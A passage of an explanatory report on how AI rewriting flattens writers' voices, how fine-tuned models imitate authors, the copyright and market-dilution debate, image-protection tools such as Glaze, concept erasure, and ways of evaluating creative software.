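The rewrites also changed how people explained themselves. Words such as "because" became rarer, while phrases such as "looking back" became more common. The narrators sounded less as if they were in the middle of something and more as if they had already made sense of it.

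GPT-5.4 made contractions rarer in the transcripts of speech but slightly more common in written recollections, which were already fairly formal. The model therefore didn't simply make everything more formal, and the pattern is what we would expect if it were pulling both kinds of story towards a middle level of formality.

GPT-5.4 changed the stories least, with an average effect of $d = 0.60$ across the 13 markers, compared with 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Van Nuenen also tested whether software could match each rewrite to its original among all 300 stories. It succeeded for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 per cent for guessing. This test is harder than ordinary authorship attribution because the software had only one short text per author and compared only style.

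A human editor might well have added commas and removed contractions too, but van Nuenen's study had no human editors for comparison. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that comparison by setting AI revisions against students' revisions of their own work. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student received an expert's feedback on a first draft and then wrote a second. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

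The students mostly changed only a few things, and the frequency of any one part of speech, such as nouns or pronouns, typically changed by less than 5 per cent. Given a general instruction to revise the essay, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent. The models also changed the essays in similar ways, while the students' changes varied widely. The students were revising their own work, so a professional editor might have changed more. Still, the comparison suggests that the models changed much more than the feedback required.

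### Why edited text can pass as human

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that AI-edited texts differ only slightly from their human originals on many measures of style. Those measures make it fairly easy to tell human writing from text AI wrote from scratch, but not from text AI edited.

Detecting AI editing and identifying a text's author are different tasks. Suppose one writer's sentences average 8 words and another's average 30, and an AI assistant brings both to about 18. The average then doesn't identify the writer, and it doesn't reveal the AI's involvement either, because many people write sentences of that length. Malik and Awan call this combination "double erasure", and warn that heavily rewritten messages may evade AI detectors as well as hiding their authors. Labelling a text as AI-assisted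 would solve only half of this problem, because readers still wouldn't know how much of the author's style is left.

The size of the change varies, though. The vocabulary in van Nuenen's rewrites became much more varied, while *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* found only a small increase after editing.

### Asking the model to keep the author's voice

In van Nuenen's study, asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32 per cent, from $d = 1.11$ to 0.76. Most of the stylistic markers still moved in the same direction as without the instruction, but with GPT-5.4 and Claude, contractions became slightly more common instead of rarer, and sentences became shorter instead of longer.

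The request more than halved the increases in emotional words and word length, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15 per cent. Deleting the word "improve" from the instruction didn't help at all. The average change was 1.16 when the models were simply told to rewrite the story.

Asking Claude to preserve the author's voice made the stories more alike than simply asking it to improve them. The request to improve them narrowed the variation between stories on 78 per cent of 58 stylistic features, compared with 95 per cent for the request to preserve the voice. In one story, about someone who messaged a stranger who seemed unhappy, Claude added the line "Something inside me shifted". Van Nuenen suggests that the model may have interpreted the instruction as permission to make the voice more expressive. That would explain the example, but the study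 didn't test it. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the request to preserve the voice had little or no such effect on similarity.

Malik and Awan also tried instructing the AI to preserve the author's voice. This helped the simpler program recognise authors, but the rewritten text still lacked most of what LUAR relied on. Writers can recover some of their style by editing the AI's text, although *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found that the edited text remained closer to the AI's style than to their own.

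### When many writers use the same editor

If rewriting pulls each text towards the middle, a large collection of rewritten texts should vary less. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The study covers more than 880,000 texts from seven collections.

The study's best-known result is that AI rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50 per cent. To test this, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 2,000 of the 880,000 texts. Half were Reddit stories and half were abstracts of computer-science papers, all from before ChatGPT. The researchers scored each text for complexity and compared how widely the scores varied before and after rewriting.

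Variation here means the statistical variance, which uses squared distances from the average and so makes the change look bigger. A fall of 21 to 50 per cent in the variance is a fall of about 11 to 29 per cent in the standard deviation. In one exception, the complexity of the abstracts became more varied when Llama 3 corrected their syntax and grammar.

Most of the other texts, about 778,000 in all, were used for a comparison over time. Variation in complexity declined after ChatGPT's release among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts, but the pattern differed between them. Among the abstracts, the decline had begun before ChatGPT and then became steeper. Among Reddit stories, the decline was gradual, with no sudden drop. News articles showed a sudden drop, but the amount of AI-written text in earlier months did not help predict the decline, whereas it did for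 the other two. Like other before-and-after comparisons, this one is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment.

Sourati and colleagues also trained programs to predict writers' traits, such as age, gender, personality and political affiliation, from their texts, then ran them on the originals and the rewrites. The average score was about six points lower for the rewrites, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score for age fell most, from 35.1 to 26.0, close to the 24.4 expected from guessing. The score for gender fell from 69.4 to 62.3, still well above the 49.5 expected from guessing.

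The six-point drop is not comparable to Malik and Awan's 66.5. A program that predicts gender starts only about 20 points above guessing, so its accuracy has much less room to fall than that of a program that picks the right blogger out of 50. Traits are also coarser than identity, so rewriting could remove everything that distinguishes one 60-year-old from another and still leave signs that both are about 60.

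AI rewriting weakened the link between pronouns and extraversion but not the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study.

The errors also followed a pattern. Once AI had rewritten the texts, the programs more often misclassified younger authors as older, women as men, and Republicans as Democrats. So the common style that the models push writing towards is closer to some people's style than to others'. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that suggestions from GPT-4o moved Indian writers towards American writing more than they moved American writers towards Indian writing.

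### What writers notice

Software may detect a loss of voice that the writer doesn't feel, so writers' own judgments of their texts matter. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked.

The researchers classed 28 of the 55 people as light users, who said the AI had generated less than 40 per cent of their essay and whose chat records supported this. The other 27 relied on it heavily. Twelve of the light users refused to have it generate any of the essay.

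Heavy users of AI were much less likely than people who wrote without it to feel that the essay was in their own voice, and they felt somewhat less creative. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result, and they reported about as much struggle in writing it, even though the AI had done much of the writing. Light users' answers and essays were similar to those of people who wrote without AI.

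A company that asks its users only whether they are satisfied would therefore miss the loss of voice, even though the users had noticed it. It could just as easily also ask them whether the text sounds like them.

The heavy users also wrote neutral essays more often. Their share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher than that of people who wrote without AI, according to a language model that classified the essays. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey what the writers really think.

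That may be true, but the random assignment doesn't establish it, because it determined only who had access to the AI. Participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more likely to let the AI write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. The same problem affects the reports of lost voice, but less seriously, since people would hardly be expected to hear their own voice in text they didn't write. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid the problem, but would mix heavy users with people who barely used the tool.

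### Does the meaning survive?

Sourati and colleagues and van Nuenen conclude that AI rewriting changes a text's style but mostly keeps its meaning. Malik and Awan also report high similarity in meaning. But Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that AI rewriting changes the meaning significantly, even when the writer asks only for grammar corrections.

The studies disagree partly because they compare the rewrites with different things. Van Nuenen used MiniLM, the small encoder described earlier, as did Abdulhai and colleagues. In Van Nuenen's study, the average cosine similarity between a story and its rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for two randomly chosen stories. By that standard, the rewrites stayed very close. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' revisions with the students' own, and by that standard the models moved the essays a long way, which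 can be true even of a rewrite that counts as very close by Van Nuenen's standard.

Neither comparison can establish whether the meaning has changed, because a text can contradict its original and still score as very similar. One student wrote of self-driving cars that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and concluded that America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to revise the essay for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's point and no longer supports the conclusion, which Claude kept. The two versions still share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings would probably be close. The 87 per cent of rewrites that scored above 0.95 for similarity in Sourati and colleagues' study could include errors like this one.

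The evidence that even light editing changes meaning is weaker than Abdulhai and colleagues suggest. For "minimal" edits, they asked the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which most people would not call minimal. In the main grammar test, they also gave the models the expert's feedback, which included comments on claims, evidence and reasoning, so changes to the argument may have been responses to that advice. Without the feedback, grammar edits moved the essays much less. The average shift for GPT-5-mini was 0.013, compared with 0.042 with feedback, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar difference.

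The kind of text probably matters as well. A story about a break-up is still about the same break-up after the AI adds commas, but adding or removing a single "not" can reverse an argument. When heavy users had the AI write their essays, there was often no earlier draft whose meaning it could preserve.

A more direct test would be to have people read either the original or the rewrite, but not both, and write down what the author is claiming. Researchers could then count how often the answers differ. Abdulhai and colleagues give several examples of reversed or softened conclusions, but examples can't show how common these changes are.

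## What happens to artists whose style a tool can imitate, and what protects them?

An artist whose style a tool can imitate may have to compete with cheap work in that style, and little currently protects her. Copyright generally covers particular works, not styles. Tools that alter pictures before an artist posts them protect some pictures much better than others, and removing a style from a model also affects its other images. Nobody knows how much income artists have lost to imitations, because the best evidence concerns AI competition in general.

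AI assistants often fail to keep a writer's voice when they revise a draft, even when the writer asks them to. Expert readers mostly found that they were also bad at imitating a famous novelist, until researchers trained a model on the novelist's own books.

### How well can a model imitate an author?

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked human writers and language models to imitate award-winning authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The humans were 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, who earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. For each assignment, they received 20 passages by one author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of one further passage. They then wrote up to 450 words in that style, using the content of the summary. The study covered 50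 authors, with three human excerpts for each.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first did the task from the same instructions. The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each one. For each author, they trained a separate version of GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the passages. They left the passages the test was based on out of the training data, and checked that the new excerpts did not copy the books word for word.

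Readers compared one human excerpt with one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. Some judged which was better written. Others also saw the author's real passage and judged which excerpt better captured its style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the ordinary readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online.

| Readers and type of AI | Chose the AI for style | Chose the AI for quality |
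|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 29% | 27% |
| Ordinary readers, prompted models | 51% | 57% |
| Experts, fine-tuned models | 74% | 58% |
| Ordinary readers, fine-tuned models | 80% | 70% |

The percentages in the first two rows are calculated from odds ratios, which look more dramatic. When experts judged the style of the fine-tuned models, the odds ratio was 8.16, though they chose the AI roughly three times as often as the human. The ratio is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human. With a 74 per cent chance of choosing the AI, that is 0.74/0.26 divided by 0.26/0.74, or about 8.

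Ordinary readers preferred the AI excerpts overall across thousands of comparisons, but they often disagreed with one another about a particular pair. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.26, while the experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that experts disliked. In the University of Michigan School of Information interview *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says these habits included over-explained emotions and stock metaphors. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models.

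The fine-tuned models beat the human imitators by a statistically clear margin on style for 26 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 21. Dhillon names Tony Tulathimutte as one author whose style the model still struggled to capture. He suggests that Tulathimutte has published too few books for the model to learn from, and that his internet slang and abrupt changes of tone are hard to copy. The second explanation is more convincing, because the amount of training text had almost no relationship with how well the models imitated each of the 30 authors.

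The study shows that a model can beat human writers at imitating an author, which is a narrower finding than its title suggests. Nobody asked readers whether they preferred the AI's writing to the real author's. The fine-tuned models had also learned from an author's complete works, while the human writers were given 20 passages. Each fine-tuned model contributed just one excerpt, so the result for any single author could be largely due to chance.

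Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, with a range of $25 to $276, while the writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The lower price covers only raw text, which somebody still has to turn into a novel. Dhillon expects models to be able to sustain an author's voice over a whole book before they can sustain a coherent plot.

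Some writers found the results upsetting. *Can Good Writing Be Generative? (2026)*, a companion study, reports that after learning they had preferred the AI's writing, many came to value writing for the experience of doing it rather than for the quality of the text. That may be a good reason to write, but it does not help anyone earn a living from it.

### What harm have imitations done?

Artists and their representatives have told the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, that they fear lost income, search results full of imitations, and a style that no longer identifies the person who developed it. The Office took these concerns seriously in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (July 2024), but it relied on what people told it and did not measure the losses.

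Of the possible harms to these artists, lost income has the most evidence, though that evidence is indirect. Some illustrators on Pixiv posted less after an image generator launched, but they had not necessarily lost commissions, and most of the AI-generated pictures probably did not imitate any particular artist.

The most detailed figures come from self-published novels. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched them to daily sales. Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20 per cent of the sample and earned 11.3 per cent of the revenue around the time of their release. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second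 quarter of 2026.

The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. These figures are weaker evidence of a flooded market than they seem. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so the first quarter includes only that quarter's releases, while the last includes more than three years' worth. The number of titles would have grown greatly even if authors had released books at a constant rate, and revenue would have grown more slowly because older books usually sell less.

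A better comparison counts each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. Between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025, average revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. It fell in seven of the eight when the researchers counted only books with no detected AI text, so AI books that sold badly do not fully explain the fall. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common. Revenue there for books without AI text rose by 35 per cent.

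We would expect this pattern if AI books were taking sales from human authors, but genres differ in many other ways, and the researchers describe their results as associations. The study also cannot show how much of the competition came from imitations of particular authors. It used a newer version of Pangram, the detector that had missed 97 per cent of the excerpts from models fine-tuned on one author. If the new version has a similar weakness, the study may have counted some of the best imitations as books with no AI text.

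An anonymous artist told the Copyright Office that on 29 November 2023 the top result of a Google search for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of her work. That is a serious problem for someone whose clients look for her online, but this is the only example in the evidence about search results, and one search on one day cannot show how common the problem is.

The third harm, that people stop associating a style with the artist known for it, is the hardest to measure. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson told the Office that people sometimes publicly associate an artist's name with more AI-made pictures than the artist ever produced. If this continues, a viewer who sees heavy black line may no longer think of the illustrator known for it. The fine-tuning study makes this plausible for writers, since both groups of readers thought the AI captured an author's style better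 than a trained human did. But the readers knew which author the excerpts were meant to imitate, so the study didn't test whether they would connect the style with that author on their own. To test the claimed harm, researchers would need to show people a picture or passage, ask who made it, and repeat the question as imitations spread.

### Why copyright doesn't cover a style

US copyright law protects the way a particular work expresses something, but leaves ideas, methods and concepts free for anyone to use. Courts have generally treated style as free to use too. The U.S. Copyright Office also points out that protecting style would be difficult in practice, because an artist's style usually can't be defined separately from the works in which it appears.

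Suppose a novelist asks an image generator for a lighthouse in the style of an illustrator who works in heavy black line. If the tool produces a new picture in that style, the illustrator probably has no copyright claim over it. If it reproduces the composition and details of a lighthouse she has already drawn, she may have one, because the output copies her work. Some legal scholars think the boundary is less clear. Benjamin Sobel argues that some of what people call style is sometimes protected.

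Other laws may help the artist. If the novelist sells the picture as the artist's work, that could be passing off, which US trademark law prohibits. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, told the Office that imitating a creator's style may be unfair or deceptive, for instance when it misleads buyers or exploits the creator's reputation. Some states also give people a right of publicity, which covers commercial use of their identity, and a few courts have applied it to a performer's or athlete's distinctive style. None of these laws clearly covers an honestly labelled imitation.

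In its 2024 report, the Office recommended a new federal law against unauthorised digital copies of people's faces and voices, but did not recommend that the law cover artistic style. It thought existing laws might be enough, and was open to reconsidering if they proved inadequate.

### The market-dilution argument

Authors and artists have therefore shifted their focus from what a model produces to how a company trained it. Companies copy works to train their models, and in the United States copying without permission can be lawful if it counts as fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on the market for it. Market dilution is the argument that, under the fourth factor, courts should count the harm from a flood of competing works, even if none of them copies anything.

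The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) accepts this argument but calls it "uncharted territory". The Office reasons that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the AI learned from. It adds that imitating a creator's style can harm her market in the same way, although copyright does not protect the style itself. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes both ideas as more novel than the usual forms of market harm, such as lost sales and licence fees.

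Technology companies argued against such a broad reading when the Office asked for comments. Meta cited a case in which a court had said that copying does not weigh against fair use if it merely helps someone enter the market for the same type of work. Another company warned that counting competition with a whole class of works as harm could amount to banning the technology.

In June 2025, two Californian judges ruled on training AI with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the 13 authors who sued had not brought adequate evidence of dilution. He accepted the theory of dilution and set out what later plaintiffs would need to show, including whether AI books compete with theirs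 and how much this reduces their sales.

Chhabria thought that dilution would do little harm to well-known authors with distinctive styles and would mainly crowd out newcomers. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree, because readers in their experiment liked imitations of just such well-known authors. But people who buy an Agatha Christie novel usually want one by Agatha Christie, and the readers couldn't act on that kind of preference because they weren't told who had written what. Chhabria could still be right about famous authors, at least where sellers say honestly who or what wrote a book.

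Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that courts should treat imitating an author with a general model differently from doing so with a model fine-tuned on that author's works. A general model has many uses that don't threaten any one writer, while a model fine-tuned to produce more of a single author's work has few other uses. In their view, copying an author's works to fine-tune a model should not be fair use when the purpose is imitation.

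The first ruling on AI training from a US appeals court gives this distinction some support. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit decided against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court held that copyright protected 2,243 of Westlaw's short summaries of legal points and that Ross had not made fair use of them. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a rightsholders' group, presents the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Ross had copied its rival's material to build a direct substitute, which is closer to tuning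 a model on one illustrator's work to undercut her than to training a general chatbot.

The next important decision may come from a federal court in New York that is handling a group of copyright cases against OpenAI. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA calls these cases the most important opportunity yet to settle whether AI training is fair use, and argues that it is. Two briefs filed in October take opposing sides. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that market dilution is a speculative, collective harm that fits poorly with a law of individual rights, though he allows that some indirect substitution might count in the right circumstances. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training does not transform the works enough to be fair use, and that it can harm an existing market for training licences.

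### Europe and the United Kingdom

Copyright in the EU and the UK also protects expression but not style. There is less room to argue market dilution there, because both have lists of specific exceptions rather than an open-ended fair-use defence like the American one. A 2019 EU directive allows companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, while the UK's 2014 exception covers only non-commercial research.

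In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. A British illustrator may therefore find it hard to use UK law against a model trained abroad.

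Fine-tuning could still get a company into legal trouble if the model reproduces works as well as a style. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned English and Dutch models on a fairly small set of works, in question-and-answer form, and scored them on measures related to infringement under EU law. Both models scored close to the maximum, and the paper warns that fine-tuning can create a precise tool for reproducing particular works. The author-specific versions of GPT-4o produced text that had little overlap with the original passages, so fine-tuned models do not always reproduce the works they are trained on. The outcome probably depends on how the developers train the model and what they ask it for.

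### The case against a right in style

Congress could give artists ownership of their styles, but there are good reasons not to. Artists have always learned by imitating one another. An illustrator who works in heavy black line may have learned it from woodcuts, comics and a teacher she admired. If styles had owners, any of the artists she learned from, or their heirs, might be able to stop her from working. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, both told the Copyright Office that a right in style would hold back later artists. The Motion Picture Association, whose members own many valuable copyrights, pointed out that the law gives nobody exclusive rights over a style.

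A court would also have to decide where one style ends and another begins. Heavy black line alone is too common to belong to anyone. Combining it with tilted horizons and an absence of faces makes the style more distinctive, but the illustrator may drop the tilted horizons next year, and another artist may have used all three features first. When a right is hard to define, it tends to favour whoever can afford a longer lawsuit, and a freelance illustrator is unlikely to be that person.

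Those who want more protection reply that a model can produce thousands of pictures in a day, while a human imitator needs years of practice and works far more slowly. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office rejects the argument that training must be lawful because it resembles human learning. It says that people retain imperfect impressions of what they read or see, whereas training involves perfect copies. It adds that wanting to learn does not entitle a student to copy every book in a library.

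This reply supports regulating copying or the use of machines, which does not require giving anyone ownership of a style. Adobe has proposed a narrower right that would let artists sue people who intentionally use AI to imitate their personal style for commercial gain. It would not apply to a student imitating a style in a sketchbook, but courts would still have to decide what counts as an artist's personal style.

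A rule against copying may not protect an artist from a tool that imitates her style. Suppose a company pays ten illustrators to draw in another illustrator's heavy black line and trains a model only on their pictures. The company has copied none of her work, so the market-dilution argument gives her no claim, but the model could compete with her as cheaply as one trained on her work. Whether she has been wronged depends on whether the objection is to unauthorised copying or to the competition, and copyright can address only the copying.

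### Altering pictures before publishing them

Some artists try to make their pictures harder for AI models to learn from. Researchers at the University of Chicago developed Glaze, the best-known tool for this. It makes changes to a finished picture that people can barely see but that should cause a model to detect a different style.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the steps. Glaze first compares the artist's style with those of artists whose work is in the public domain. It picks a target style that is different enough to mislead a model but not so different that the changes would become obvious. It then makes a hidden version of the picture in the target style, with the colours and composition mostly intact. Finally, it makes small changes to the original so that its embedding moves towards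 that of the hidden version. If $x$ is the original, $x_T$ the hidden version and $\Phi$ the software that turns a picture into an embedding, Glaze looks for a change $\delta$ that makes

$$\lVert \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_T) \rVert$$

as small as possible while keeping the visible difference below a limit that the artist sets. The expression measures the distance between the two embeddings. A model that trains on the altered picture should then learn something closer to the target style than to the artist's own.

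Nightshade, from the same group, is designed to distort what a model learns about a subject. For example, it alters a picture of a dog so that a model learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat. This could deter companies from taking pictures without permission, but it does not hide an artist's style.

Early tests found that Glaze greatly distorted attempts to learn an artist's style and kept some of its effect after people compressed or resized the picture. But Martin and colleagues report that other researchers have since detected and removed the changes made by both Glaze and Nightshade. In some cases people could not reliably tell the cleaned pictures from the unprotected originals. Pictures with flat colours and little texture were easier to clean than heavily textured ones. Martin and colleagues also found that applying one protection after another made the changes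 easier to detect, so an artist who uses both tools may not be safer.

The protection is uneven even before anyone tries to remove it. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six methods similar to Glaze, but not Glaze itself, on 300 artworks ranging from historical paintings to digital art. For each artwork, they tuned the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 on either the original or the protected version and compared the resulting imitations. They counted an artwork as protected if its score reached the level at which human raters judged that about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use.

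When the researchers applied the same method at the same strength to every artwork, about 18 per cent fell short of that level on each of two measures of style. Among the hardest quarter to protect, nearly half fell short. An artwork that one method protected poorly also tended to get poor protection from the others, so switching tools would not have helped its artist much.

The level is not very demanding, since about half of the imitations can remain usable. An imitator who wants one book cover can generate 20 and keep the best. The researchers also tested a stricter level, at which about 80 per cent of the imitations had to fail. Although they allowed more visible changes, 34.5 per cent of the artworks fell short of this level on one measure of style and 11.6 per cent on the other.

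Kang and colleagues reduced the number of failures by choosing the method and strength separately for each artwork. Their software runs one short trial, predicts how well each option would work, and picks the weakest one that should be enough. At the less demanding level, this cut the share of poorly protected artworks from about 18 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. The software also warns artists when it predicts that no option will work. This could be its most useful feature, because an artist can then decide not to post the picture. When the imitator tried hard to remove the protection, no option protected many of the artworks.

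These results are weak evidence about the newest image generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was released in 2022, and Stable Diffusion XL, the most recent model in the study, in 2023. Methods that work against these models may fail or work better against a system such as Nano Banana or FLUX.2, and an artist has no easy way to find out which.

An artist also cannot protect copies of her work that companies have already downloaded. Nor can she update the protected copies that other people have saved, so an imitator can keep one and wait for software that defeats the protection. Writers have even fewer options, because the tools that protect images rely on changes too small to see, and any change to a word is visible.

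### Removing a style from a model

For concept erasure, an engineer starts with a trained model, the artist's name, and usually a list of things the model should still be able to draw. The engineer then changes some of the model's weights, through further training or direct editing, so that a request with the artist's name produces roughly what the model would have drawn without the name. For example, if the artist is an illustrator who draws with a heavy black line, a request for a lighthouse in her style should still produce a lighthouse, but without that line.

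Artist styles seem harder to remove cleanly from an image model than other concepts. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, compared more than 70 erased artist styles with similar numbers of ordinary objects and celebrities. The model they studied has 16 cross-attention layers, which connect the words of a request to the picture. They replaced these layers one at a time with the same layer from the edited model to estimate how much each contributed to the erasure.

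| | Artist styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect from the top layer | 21% | 26% | 72% |
| Share from the top five layers | 66% | 70% | 89% |
| Effective number of layers, out of 16 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

The last row adapts the effective number of ideas to layers, using a slightly different formula, $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is each layer's share of the effect. A celebrity's face depends mostly on a few layers, so an engineer can remove it with a small edit, while an artist's style is spread across most of the layers. But the figures for objects are nearly as high as those for styles, so the evidence doesn't support the sharp line the researchers draw between the two.

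Their results on side effects are more worrying for other artists. For each erased concept, they checked 24 others, eight of them closely related, eight moderately related and eight distant. If the damage were spread evenly, a third would fall on each group. On one of their two measures, when a style was erased, 34.5 per cent of the damage fell on closely related concepts and 32.5 per cent on distant ones. When an object was erased, the figures were 39.4 and 29.4 per cent. Erasing a style therefore seems to affect unrelated subjects almost as much as similar ones, which makes it difficult to list in advance everything the model should keep. These figures are shares of the damage and do not show how large it was.

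The researchers propose leaving the model's weights unchanged and weakening an artist's style only when somebody asks for that style. Their software compares the model's internal responses to related requests, estimates which part carries the style, and reduces that part while the model generates the image. They report that this weakens the artist's characteristic brushstrokes, textures and colours while changing the objects and composition less than other methods do.

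Engineers have extended concept erasure to newer types of image model, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, but a concept that seems to be gone when people make ordinary requests can reappear when they word their requests differently. Simple filters that block artists' names have also proved unreliable. Erasure also affects only the model that the engineer has changed, so an illustrator who persuades one company to remove her style would still have to ask all the others, and she could do nothing about copies of an openly published model that people had already downloaded.

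## How can a tool's creative content and inner workings be evaluated?

Evaluators can judge the work a tool produces, ask users what working with it was like, or study the model inside it. Expert readers are probably the best judges of a single story, but they are slow and expensive, and language models are not yet a good replacement for them. Neither experts nor language models can detect homogenisation by scoring works one at a time. Studies have found parts of image models that respond strongly to artists' names, but they can't yet show how much a given artist influenced a given picture.

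### What makes work creative?

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with things that are new, surprising and valuable. She separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, she is creative in the personal sense, although Shakespeare had the idea first. Boden says we might give the girl less credit if an adult had fed her the key ideas in conversation.

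A writer who takes a plot from a chatbot is in a similar position. But homogenisation also involves comparing a work with what other people are making at the same time, which neither kind of newness covers. A plot could be new to each of ten writers and new in history, and still appear in all ten stories.

Boden also describes three kinds of surprise. An idea may be statistically unlikely, it may fit a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed, or it may have seemed impossible until somebody thought of it. Software can estimate the first kind from the probability a language model assigns to a text, but a random string of words would also score as very surprising.

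### Judging the product or the process

Researchers who build creative software disagree about whether to judge a program only by what it makes or also by how it makes it. Colton (2008) sets out both sides in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*. Graeme Ritchie, who prefers to judge only the product, argues that we normally judge human creativity by what people produce and can't reliably observe the process behind it.

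Colton, who developed a painting program called The Painting Fool, replies with an invented example. An art lover sees two paintings of apparently random dots. One artist explains that each dot represents a friend, and that its colour shows her feelings about them and its position shows how close they are. The other says he dabbed the dots on at random. The art lover wants the first painting, but when he returns he can't tell which one it is, so he buys neither. Colton thinks this decision is perfectly reasonable, and proposes judging whether a program's behaviour shows skill, appreciation and imagination.

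The example is persuasive for modern painting but less so for other work. A position statement, *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, accepts that people can find a joke funny without knowing how it was produced.

Jordanous (2016), in *Four PPPPerspectives on computational creativity in theory and in practice*, argues that evaluation should consider the producer and the environment as well as the product and the process. The environment matters most for homogenisation, because a story can lose its novelty when hundreds of similar ones appear, even if its text stays the same.

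Some researchers would deny that a model's process can be creative. In *BRAID Researchers' Response to the call for contributions on artificial intelligence*, Miltner, Moruzzi and colleagues (2025) argue that a creative process requires an agent with intentions. A guideline doesn't have to settle this, because readers lose the same variety whether or not the software causing the loss counts as creative.

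Ritchie's point about observing the process is also weaker for a writing assistant than for a novelist working without one, because the assistant's software can record every suggestion and whether the writer accepted, changed or ignored it. If one writer wrote every sentence of a story and another accepted suggestions for half of theirs, the stories could be equally good, and only the record would show the difference.

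### Fourteen questions about a short story

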